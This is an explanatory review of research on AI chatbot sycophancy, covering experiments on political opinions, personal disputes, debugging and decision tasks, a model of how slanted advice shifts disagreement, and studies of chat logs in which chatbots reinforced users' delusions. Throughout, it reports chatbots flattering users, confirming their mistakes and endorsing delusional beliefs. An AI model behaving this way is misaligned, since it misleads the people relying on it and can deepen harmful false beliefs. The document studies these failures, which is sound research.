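Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI's Poker Face* that flattery and opposition can occur in the same conversation. They studied 616 people in four groups. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The chatbot held the first position with one group, the second with another, and had no assigned position with the third. The fourth group recorded their own views without talking to a chatbot. Opinions moved towards whichever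 position the chatbot held. When it had no assigned position, they moved in favour of feminism, which suggests that both the model's own leaning and its agreement with people influenced them.

A second model classified nearly all the conversations as sycophantic, partly because the chatbot softened its disagreement so much. This sycophancy was not associated with changes of opinion. That is only weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect, because there were few non-sycophantic conversations to compare with, and the researchers did not assign people to more and less sycophantic versions of the chatbot. The experiment shows that a chatbot can be pleasant throughout a conversation and still change people's minds.

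The political experiments also provide a rough test of whether readers discount arguments against their own view. If they discounted them strongly, the questioning chatbot should have moved them much less than the validating one. It moved them about 85% as far, even though, according to Rathje and colleagues, people saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and sycophantic ones as unbiased. The comparison is imperfect because the two chatbots' arguments may not have been equally good, and people already at the end of the scale could not become more extreme. None of these results shows whether anyone's opinion became more accurate, because questions such as how strictly to control guns have no agreed answer.

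### What the agreeable model is compared with

How harmful sycophancy appears in an experiment depends on what the comparison group talks to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on the subject, which concern quarrels between people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster is in the wrong. The voters had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the voters.

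In the third experiment, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the chatbot took their side than when it didn't:

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
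| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The tone of the reply and its label made no detectable difference to either rating. People also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the chatbots' instructions for the live chats in an earlier version of the paper. They told one version of GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Because the critical chatbot was not neutral, the differences in the table's last row combine the effect of being defended with the effect of being blamed, and we can't tell how much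 each contributed.

This matters less for the imagined disputes, because the critical reply at least matched the voters' verdict. People's own conflicts had no such verdict. The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants were presumably in the right, and the critical chatbot would have misled them. The live experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict can shift how people judge their own behaviour, but not that people who heard agreement judged it less accurately than those who heard criticism.

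Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. If that is common, a chatbot can reinforce someone's view just by helping with a request and not objecting. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes two experiments with a neutral chatbot for comparison, but they measured how supported people felt and how they expected a conversation with someone they knew to go. They therefore do not show whether agreement or blame did more to change judgements of fault.

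The wording of the replies suggests how the sycophantic advice worked. It was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which is often the main disconfirming information in a quarrel.

People who considered the adviser more objective were also more affected by its sycophancy. The theory of the naive reader predicts this, since advice from an impartial source deserves more weight. However, people rated the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because the reply had convinced them.

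### Advice built on the user's own mistakes

Tasks with right answers avoid some of these difficulties. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked 24 students to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four deliberate faults. Each student worked on one program with a highly sycophantic version of GPT-4.1 and on the other with a less sycophantic version. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each program.

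The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale from the faulty version's performance (0%) to that of a fully repaired one (100%). Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was not distinguishable from no improvement.

Before either chatbot replied, another model compared the student's message with the solutions and listed the student's likely misconceptions. Both chatbots received this list. The researchers told the sycophantic one to validate the student anyway, while the less sycophantic one got no further instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions. An ordinary chatbot has no such list, so the less sycophantic chatbot was better equipped to correct students than an ordinary one would be. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy.

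Before and after using each chatbot, students rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. Their mistaken beliefs moved towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot but did not improve detectably with the more sycophantic one. Beliefs that were already correct did not change significantly with either. The number of statements students got right did not differ detectably between the chatbots, so the corrections mainly changed how confident students were.

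Students followed the two chatbots' advice about equally often, and a similar share of their questions contained a misconception. Yet they spent 47.4% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot and only 3% over-relying on the other. Part of this difference comes from how Bo and colleagues defined over-reliance, as following advice that confirmed a mistaken idea. A chatbot that rarely confirms mistaken ideas gives students few chances to do that. Still, the comparison shows that students who were about as willing to follow either chatbot's advice got very different results because the advice was different.

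In a pilot, the two chatbots behaved much the same when people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, so Bo and colleagues encouraged students to state their own theories first. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what happens when people ask leading questions, but it probably overstates how often sycophancy causes trouble among people who don't ask them.

A chatbot may also repeat people's mistakes when nobody has told it to agree. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave 60 people with little chatbot experience a series of imaginary survival situations. Participants ranked items by importance, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. The researchers compared the six highest-ranked items with experts' choices, using a score that gives more weight to items near the top. GPT-4o did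 not have the experts' rankings.

Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items the experts had not chosen. For each additional wrong item, GPT-4o's advice contained about 0.26 more wrong items. People who started with better rankings also got better advice. When GPT-4o repeated a larger share of someone's wrong items, their final ranking was worse. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the predicted score was 0.092 lower when GPT-4o repeated all of them than when it repeated none.

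Koyuturk and colleagues call this "contextual sycophantic dependence", but they did not randomly assign people to good and bad starting rankings. People who rank the items well may also describe the situation more clearly, ask better questions and challenge weak suggestions. Any of these would improve the advice even if GPT-4o ignored the ranking. Task difficulty could have a similar effect, since people and GPT-4o would presumably both make more mistakes in harder scenarios.

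GPT-4o and the user might also make the same mistake independently. If an item looks useful but experts consider it worthless, GPT-4o might recommend it without seeing the user's list, and the analysis would still count it as a repeated error. People would probably also find such an item hard to give up, so repeated errors would correlate with poor final rankings even if the advice had no influence. The correlation between repeated errors and the quality of the advice is even weaker evidence, because a list with wrong items gets a lower score by definition.

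Random assignment would remove most of this uncertainty. Researchers could give each participant a good or bad ranking to present as their own, then compare the advice. They could also ask GPT-4o for its ranking with no user involved, which would show how many of the mistakes it makes by itself.

Even if GPT-4o took the errors from its users, a tendency to please them may not be the reason. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that models may reuse items simply because those items are already in the conversation. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence. If so, models would be less likely to include correct items that the user hasn't mentioned, which are the ones the user needs.

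### Noticing sycophancy and training against it

The informed reader in the simulations protects themselves by tracking how often the chatbot agrees. Most of Bo and colleagues' students did not do this. When an interviewer asked the 24 students to compare the two chatbots, 12 said they had noticed no difference, five noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and only seven described a difference related to agreement. The students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable.

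Some students noticed a difference but blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it irrelevant questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked any open questions. The second explanation is partly right, given how the chatbots behaved in the pilot, but it also let the student overlook what the chatbot was doing.

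People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants answered a questionnaire about how sycophantic a chatbot was, and rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. Those chatbots may have flattered more obviously than Bo and colleagues' chatbots, which differed mainly in whether they agreed with mistakes. But the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment were also busy with a difficult task, and one said that people who are stuck in their own heads don't notice. They also had only fifteen minutes to learn how the chatbot behaved.

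In Bo and colleagues' study, sycophancy harmed the accuracy of beliefs much less among frequent chatbot users than among other students, although frequent users were no more likely to notice it. Experience may have given them habits that protected them without their realising it, or the result may be a fluke in a small group.

Koyuturk and colleagues tested whether training could help. After the first two survival tasks, all participants watched a short video that introduced them to AI and warned them about sycophancy. A control group of 28 then got general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and supporting evidence.

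The specific training made GPT-4o less likely to give a wrong item exactly the same rank as the participant had. The odds of this were about three quarters lower than in the control group, though the estimate is imprecise (the reduction could be anywhere from 27% to 91%). But the training did not detectably reduce the share of participants' wrong items that reappeared somewhere in the advice, or improve the final rankings.

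Part of the improvement may not be due to the training. A related measure of copying was how closely GPT-4o's order of the wrong items matched the participant's. The specially trained group started higher on this measure than the control group, and an unusually high starting level tends to fall by itself. The experiment also can't show whether a general warning about sycophancy helps, because both groups got one.

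These techniques are demanding. To leave their assumptions out of a prompt, people must first recognise them as assumptions, which is difficult for the beliefs they are surest of. Asking for criticism does not require this, but they must then take the criticism seriously.

### The reader's bias stays uncontrolled

One student in Bo and colleagues' study asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it, and spent several rounds trying to make the code work. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. That sounds like automation bias, and the student might well have accepted a correction.

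The other student believed that a program could not be overfitting (learning quirks of its training examples) because it used only six features of the data. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was. The student dismissed this, did not apply the suggested repair and later rated the chatbot low for reliability. Here the chatbot provided the disconfirming information but the student rejected it, which Bo and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias.

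An average over the whole group cannot separate these two kinds of error. Most of these researchers randomly varied how much the chatbot agreed, but none varied how strongly people favoured their own views. Their results therefore show how much worse the human-AI pair does with a sycophantic model, given whatever biases the participants had. We cannot tell from these results how much of the pair's remaining error comes from the reader, or whether sycophancy harms biased readers more than open-minded ones.

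Even a precise measurement of the proportional loss might reveal nothing about the reader. In the invented example near the beginning, sycophancy halved the survival rate for both open-minded and biased readers.

An experiment could have some people bring their own answer to the chatbot and others bring a stranger's, with the same message sent in both cases, so that only the person's attachment to the answer differs. Cheng and colleagues' experiments unintentionally made a similar comparison. The chatbot's verdict changed people's sense of being in the right by 1.5 to 2 points when they imagined someone else's dispute, but by only 1 point when the conflict was their own. People may be harder to sway when they have a stake in the answer. But the live experiment also involved different disputes, a longer conversation and details that only the participant knew. Without a neutral chatbot for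 comparison, it is also unclear whether people with a real conflict were less swayed by the chatbot's agreement, by its blame or by both.

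## An experiment in which agreeable advice narrowed disagreement

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann included a condition with no advice. Without one, comparing a more agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one can't show whether people would have been better off consulting neither. An ordinary chatbot tended to side with whatever people were already inclined to do, yet people with opposite inclinations ended up closer together than they did without a chatbot. Most experts in an accompanying survey predicted the reverse.

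### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The 1,510 participants were US adults who took part online in March 2026. Each made ten decisions, picked at random from 30 that other economists had used, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not choose tasks likely to produce a particular result. Seven of the 30, such as estimating a tax bill, had a correct answer. Most of the others depended on preferences, such as how much to pay for two bags of coffee, or on guesses about other people.

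In each task, participants first said which of two options they were leaning towards. They were then randomly assigned either to decide straight away or to talk to one of two chatbots for about three minutes before deciding. Everyone did at least three tasks each way. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and were instructed to be friendly and brief, but the more sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". A pre-written first message stated the participant's leaning, and participants edited it only 14% of the time, so the chatbot nearly always had a stated view to agree with.

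In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever they sent doubled, but there was a 10% chance that the stranger would get nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a chatbot, people leaning towards a substantial gift send $1.80 on average and people leaning towards little or nothing send $0.60, a gap of $1.20. The chatbot has made choices diverge if the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $0.50, and converge if they are $1.70 and $0.70.

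### A narrower gap

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, it gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Another language model counted the arguments, and it agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with each other.

Conlon and Schwardmann combined tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages by expressing choices in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices vary. Without a chat, the gap between opposite-leaning people was 1.03 standard deviations. With the ordinary chatbot it was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth, and the two sides moved by similar amounts. In the invented example, the gap would shrink from $1.20 to about $0.95. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only the coffee task gave even weak evidence of widening, and one such result in 30 could easily be chance.

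The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect. Three of the tasks were yes-or-no choices, in which people who lean towards yes mostly choose yes. Anything that makes some of them switch, even confusion, tends to narrow the gap. When the researchers used participants' confidence instead of their choices for these three tasks, the narrowing fell to 0.14.

The table compares both chatbots with no chat. All rows except the first are in standard deviations.

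| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments supporting the person's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in the gap between people's confidence that the best choice was on a given side | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Change in errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Change in certainty about one's decision on the other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

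More sycophancy removed nearly all of the narrowing, but it didn't push choices further apart than they were without a chat. The margin of error runs from a narrowing of about 0.10 to a widening of about 0.04, which rules out a large average widening.

After making a choice, participants said how confident they were that the best option was, for example, above $1.50 rather than below it. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between people with opposite leanings by 0.12 standard deviations. They chose much as they would have without advice, but they were surer that their own side was right, which could matter if they later had a chance to reconsider.

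On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people both more accurate and more certain. It is less clear that the more sycophantic chatbot improved accuracy, because its estimated effect on errors falls to 0.04, which could be chance, when the analysis adjusts for differences between people and tasks. On tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one did.

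### How slanted advice can bring people together

One of the tasks shows how a sycophantic chatbot can still be informative. There are two bags of red and blue marbles, one 60% red and the other 60% blue, and the mostly blue bag is twice as likely to be picked. If someone draws a red marble from the picked bag, the probability that it is the mostly red bag is 43%. A chatbot that calculates this can compliment one person for leaning towards red and another for leaning towards blue, but still give both the same number. If they use it, their estimates end up closer together.

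Conlon and Schwardmann describe this with a small mathematical model. Two readers start with estimates that are a distance *G* apart. The chatbot has one piece of evidence about the best choice, *s*, but adds a slant of size β in the direction each reader is leaning. Readers expect a slant of β̄ and subtract it. They then move a fraction *w* of the way from their own estimate to the corrected advice. For the reader who leans up, the corrected advice is *s* + (β − β̄), and for the other it is *s* − (β − β̄). Subtracting one final estimate from the other gives

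$$\text{change in the gap}=w\,\big[\,2(\beta-\bar\beta)-G\,\big]$$

Both readers get the same evidence *s*, so it cancels out. The remaining terms are *wG*, which pulls the readers together, and any slant they did not expect, which pushes them apart. The unexpected slant counts twice because it moves the two readers in opposite directions.

Suppose *w* is 0.4 and the gap is 1. If the chatbot is exactly as sycophantic as the readers expect, the gap narrows by 0.4, however large the slant is. If the slant is 0.25 more than they expect, the gap narrows by 0.2. If it is 0.5 more, the two effects cancel out and the gap stays at 1. With any larger excess, the gap widens.

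The experimental results are consistent with this equation. If participants expected the ordinary chatbot's slant, *w* was about 0.21, and the more sycophantic chatbot's slant was about 0.44 standard deviations greater than they expected. The gap would start to widen at an excess of 0.51 standard deviations, so a somewhat more sycophantic chatbot might have produced the divergence that the experts predicted.

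But the results fit almost as well if readers are naive, meaning they expect no slant. If such readers move 34% of the way towards the advice, a slant of 0.2 narrows the gap by 0.21 and a slant of 0.47 narrows it by 0.03, close to the results for the two chatbots. Convergence may therefore mean only that the shared evidence outweighed the slant, not that people recognized the sycophancy. Many readers probably are naive, since participants in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

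Conlon and Schwardmann find some support for informed readers when they compare participants by how often they used AI. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, which might mean that experienced users have learned to expect flattery. If so, the equation predicts the same difference between the groups with the more sycophantic chatbot, because someone who underestimates the usual slant makes the same mistake with either chatbot. But the more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.03 in both groups.

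A simpler explanation is that frequent users give AI advice more weight (a larger *w*). That would help them with the ordinary chatbot but make little difference when the two forces nearly cancel. Frequent users also rated the conversations as more useful, which is consistent with this explanation. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish between the explanations.

It is also uncertain whether information caused the convergence. Choices converged more in conversations where the ordinary chatbot stated more checkable facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, where it mentioned a number close to that answer. But these are correlations, and the published conversations suggest that choices may have converged because the chatbot proposed compromises. One participant was leaning towards contributing little to a shared fund, and the chatbot suggested a "middle-ground option" of 40% to 50%.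 The participant put in $1.61 of $3. Another wanted to keep most of $1,000 in savings, agreed with the chatbot that an 80/20 split felt better, and invested $200.

A chatbot that habitually suggests compromises would bring opposing sides closer together even if it had no information about the best choice. It could also reduce errors on tasks where people's mistakes fall on both sides of the right answer. On tasks without a correct answer, it is unclear whether convergence is an improvement, since someone who truly wants to be generous gains nothing by moving towards the average.

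### Experts, users and other models

The expert survey covered 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only 10.0% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the one that occurred, even by the more cautious measure that treats the yes-or-no tasks separately. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones, and economists did no better than computer scientists.

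The survey's wording may have contributed to the experts' wrong predictions. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that it defined sycophancy and asked about it before asking for the prediction, so some experts may have predicted the effect of sycophancy instead of the effect of advice that happens to be sycophantic. That prediction would have been right, because sycophancy does push people apart. Nearly three quarters of the experts who predicted convergence expected flattery to backfire and make people rethink, which the experiment contradicts. Only 2.4% of all the experts predicted both that the chatbot would narrow the gap and that more sycophancy would reduce the narrowing.

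The result would have little bearing on everyday AI use if the experiment's ordinary chatbot were unusually balanced. To check, the researchers sent the 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the other chatbot in the experiment, which was more sycophantic than the ordinary one.

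However, this comparison uses only each model's first reply, and most of the failures Pulipaka and colleagues found came in later replies. Models that look alike at first could differ a great deal by the tenth reply.

Participants also did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They wanted the same chatbot again about 65% of the time, with a rate 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. These differences are tiny, but they give companies no obvious reason to increase sycophancy.

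An experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* seems to contradict this. After discussing a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% of 500 people most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best. But the neutral chatbot was much less agreeable than an ordinary one, because a second model had removed any validating language from its replies. People may prefer about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already provide. They may also want more validation when discussing a personal situation than when discussing a bag of marbles.

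### How far the result reaches

Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure the confirmation bias that participants brought to the experiment, so the results are evidence about the human-AI pair as a whole. The model evidently presented some disconfirming information and participants took it into account, since they moved away from their initial leaning.

The tasks probably triggered little confirmation bias. Few people have strong opinions about how to divide training time between two imaginary horses, and they lose nothing by admitting a mistake about it. Someone with a weak opinion should give advice a lot of weight. According to the paper, sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity is at stake.

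The experiment's moral tasks, such as sharing money, come closest to that. On these tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.07, and the margin of error ran from a narrowing of about 0.21 to a widening of about 0.07. The more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap by 0.08, which could also be chance. Results on moral tasks did not differ detectably from results on the others, but the experiment included too few moral decisions to show that convergence extends to them.

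The conversations were also short. The chatbot replied four or five times, usually in about two sentences, so the feedback between belief and reply that Chandra and colleagues simulated had little time to develop. The experiment's ten tasks did not make up for this, because each conversation was about a new subject.

Finally, an average can hide people whom the chatbot misled. Suppose that eight of ten people who lean one way move 0.2 standard deviations towards the other side and the other two move 0.25 further away from it. The group's average moves towards the other side by 0.11, about what happened with the ordinary chatbot. Before the chat, participants gave only the direction they leaned, not a number, so the experiment can't show how far any individual moved or whether a minority became more extreme.

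### No advice or neutral advice

Much of the apparent conflict between this experiment and studies that find harm comes from their different baselines. Comparing sycophantic advice with no advice shows whether consulting the chatbot helps or hurts, while comparing it with neutral advice shows how much the sycophancy harms someone who would consult the chatbot anyway. Sycophantic advice can be better than no advice and still be worse than neutral advice.

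In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the measured effect of sycophancy depended on the comparison. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost the same as with no chat, but 0.18 standard deviations wider than with the ordinary chatbot. Without the no-chat condition, the experiment would have looked like straightforward evidence that sycophantic AI increases disagreement.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it did not measure how much narrowing ordinary sycophancy prevents, but a rough estimate is possible. Raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% reduced the narrowing by 0.18, or about 0.012 per percentage point. If the same rate held down to an even split, which is outside the range of the data, a neutral chatbot would narrow the gap by about 0.36 instead of 0.22. Ordinary sycophancy would therefore prevent about two fifths of the narrowing that neutral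 advice would produce, though it would still leave people closer together than no advice would. In the mathematical model, part of the gain from neutral advice would disappear once readers learned to expect it, because they would stop correcting for a slant.

No advice is also a weak baseline, because someone without a chatbot might use a search engine or ask a friend. Participants in the no-chat condition had nothing to consult, so the experiment does not show that a sycophantic chatbot is better than a search engine or a friend.

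The live experiment on personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues had neither baseline and compared its sycophantic chatbot only with a critical one. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, so exaggerated sycophancy does not explain the harm they found, but the critical comparison might explain part of it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a further experiment, in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. This suggests that the effect shrinks when a neutral chatbot replaces the critical one, although blaming someone else is not quite the opposite of admitting fault.

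The baseline doesn't explain every result. In Rathje and colleagues' experiment, the comparison group talked about cats and dogs, which is close to no advice, yet the deliberately sycophantic chatbot still made political attitudes more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann's equation doesn't easily predict this, because a large initial gap makes widening harder and people on opposite sides of gun control start far apart.

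The difference may come from what the chatbot bases its message on. In the equation, the chatbot starts from evidence about the best choice and then slants it, so the messages to readers with opposite leanings always have something in common. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, the chatbot starts from the reader's guess instead. A chatbot instructed to validate someone's politics is closer to that case, because it can give supporters and opponents of gun control entirely different facts. Rathje and colleagues' ordinary chatbot had no such instructions and did not significantly increase extremity, which fits the result of the 30 tasks.

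## Records of real conversations

The conversations in the 30-task experiment were short and about unfamiliar tasks. Logs of real use can cover months of conversation about a belief that the user already held. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the log of Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. The log has over a million words. Logs can also show what happens when a user returns another day and the chatbot has notes from earlier conversations.

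But nobody randomly assigned Brooks to a sycophantic chatbot, so we can't know what he would have believed after a month with a different one. People who share their logs are also unlikely to be typical users. A log records what someone typed, which may differ from what they believe, and it often gives no way to check whether the belief is true. If a user writes that their partner is lying to them and the chatbot agrees, a researcher usually can't tell whether the chatbot has confirmed a false belief.

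### The two-way hypothesis

In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that a chatbot's sycophancy and a user's confirmation bias can strengthen each other. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more certain and says so, and the chatbot's next reply builds on the stronger statement. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

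To test whether this could happen, they simulated 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played an employee with some degree of paranoia, who asked whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The other played the chatbot in one of six styles, from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. Another copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The rating of each speaker's message predicted the rating of the other's next message, even after allowing for how paranoid the other already sounded. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

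Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that this simulation can't show much about human thinking. The simulated user was also a language model, so the chatbot's influence on it may only reflect the tendency of language models to reuse whatever a conversation contains.

### Nineteen people with delusions

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for two-way influence in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people. Some participants belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that a chatbot harmed them, and the others came through media contacts. Most participants whose chatbot is known had mainly used GPT-4o.

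A language model classified each message, using the three before it as context, by whether it endorsed a delusion. A message counted if it showed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, unless it was a joke, fiction or a hypothetical. The researchers checked a sample of the classifications against the majority view of three human raters, who agreed only moderately. Of the messages the model flagged, about a third of those from users and a quarter of those from chatbots were not delusional according to that majority. The model also missed about a fifth of the messages that the majority considered delusional.

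By this count, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. We can't conclude from this difference that the chatbots introduced the delusions, because their replies tend to be long, which leaves more room for a delusional claim, and because a reply that elaborates on the user's own theory also counts as an endorsement.

Mehta and colleagues then tried to predict which messages would be delusional from the messages before them. If $p_t$ is the probability that the user's message number $t$ endorses a delusion, their model is

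$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\alpha+\beta_{\text{bot}}\,z_{\text{bot},t}+\beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self},t}$$

Here α reflects how often the user endorses delusions when there has been no recent influence. The two *z* terms are running totals of influence, one from the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and one from the user's own. Each total follows

$$z_t=e^{-\lambda}\,(z_{t-1}+u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the number of delusional messages from that source since the user's previous turn. Every delusional message thus adds to the total, and its contribution shrinks by the same proportion at each turn. The chatbot's messages have equations of the same form, and all the totals return to zero when a new conversation starts.

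| Direction of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns of the speaker influenced | Chance that the next message is delusional, without and with one earlier delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 4.8%, 7.9% |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 7.1%, 21.2% |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 7.1%, 16.6% |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 4.8%, 9.8% |

The last column is calculated from the average estimates, assuming the conversation has no other delusional messages. A delusional message from the user triples the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional, while one from the chatbot has a much smaller effect on the user. Mehta and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot's influence lasts longer. It exceeds the user's by the third turn, but by then it raises the odds of a delusional message by only about 10%, compared with 6% for the user's.

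The chatbot's influence on itself matters more. On average across all its messages, the chatbot's earlier endorsements roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that the user sets spinning and that then keeps the delusion going. If they are right, making a chatbot less responsive to its user would solve only part of the problem, because its earlier replies would still make it more likely to endorse the delusion.

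*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports similar evidence from a small test with simulated users. Luthra got models to correct a delusion, but they affirmed it again within a few turns. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a test in which a new model is given a real conversation where an older model was sycophantic. Anthropic presents the conversation as the new model's own because this makes it harder for the model to change direction.

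For the average participant, the estimates imply that every three delusional chatbot messages lead directly to only about one more later in the conversation, so a delusional stretch would tend to die down unless the user revived it. The estimates varied between people, however, and for some of them such a stretch may have sustained itself.

### Why a better fit is not proof

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbots influenced the users by refitting the model without the link from chatbot to user. In this one-way version, the chatbot still responds to the user, but the user's messages depend only on the user's own history. The two-way model fitted better by far more than chance would explain (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters). The improvement is only about 1% of the log-likelihood, but with so many messages even a weak link is easy to detect.

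The test shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's next one. Suppose a user spends forty messages on a theory of faster-than-light travel, which was one of the subjects in these logs. The user and the chatbot will probably both endorse the theory while they discuss it. Each one's messages would then help to predict the other's, even if the user would have written the same things without the chatbot.

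Coding errors could also create a link. If the language model failed to label a user's hint at a delusion, a chatbot reply that spelled out the delusion would reveal what the user already believed. The language model's input included the preceding messages, so the model may have been more likely to label an ambiguous message delusional when it followed a delusional reply. Mehta and colleagues say that their method cannot establish cause, and that an experiment to produce such episodes would be unethical.

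The choice of participants is a further limit. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), the same team collected the logs from volunteers who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The sample therefore excludes people who told a chatbot about a strange idea and then dropped it, whether the chatbot talked them out of it or they saw through its flattery. Chatbots could have much less influence on ordinary users than on these volunteers.

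The 19 may also have been unusually vulnerable. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on cases at one large medical centre. Of these patients, 61% were having their first episode of psychosis. In such patients, it is especially hard to separate the effect of the chatbot from the course of the illness.

The analysis tracks only endorsements, which is its biggest gap on the question of what disconfirming information achieves. A chatbot message that did not endorse a delusion might have been a firm correction or an unrelated remark, and the model treats the two alike. It therefore can't show whether a correction ever led anyone to give up a delusion.

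Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but they defined sycophancy broadly. They counted summaries of what the user had just said, which appeared in 36.3% of the messages. The 37.5% of messages that attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas are more telling. In one reply, a chatbot told a user that their latest insight was the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

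### When the chatbot disagrees

Conversations with people who reported no harm better show how users normally treat contradiction. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, searched WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found 1,777 replies that clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. A language model then judged whether the user's next message pushed back, by disputing the reply or insisting on the original view. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements.

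Huang also had GPT-6 Luna play each user from the same point in the conversation. It pushed back after 27.1% of replies of either kind, because it reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right:

| Chatbot's reply | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Mistaken challenge | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Correct endorsement | 7.2% | 16.2% |
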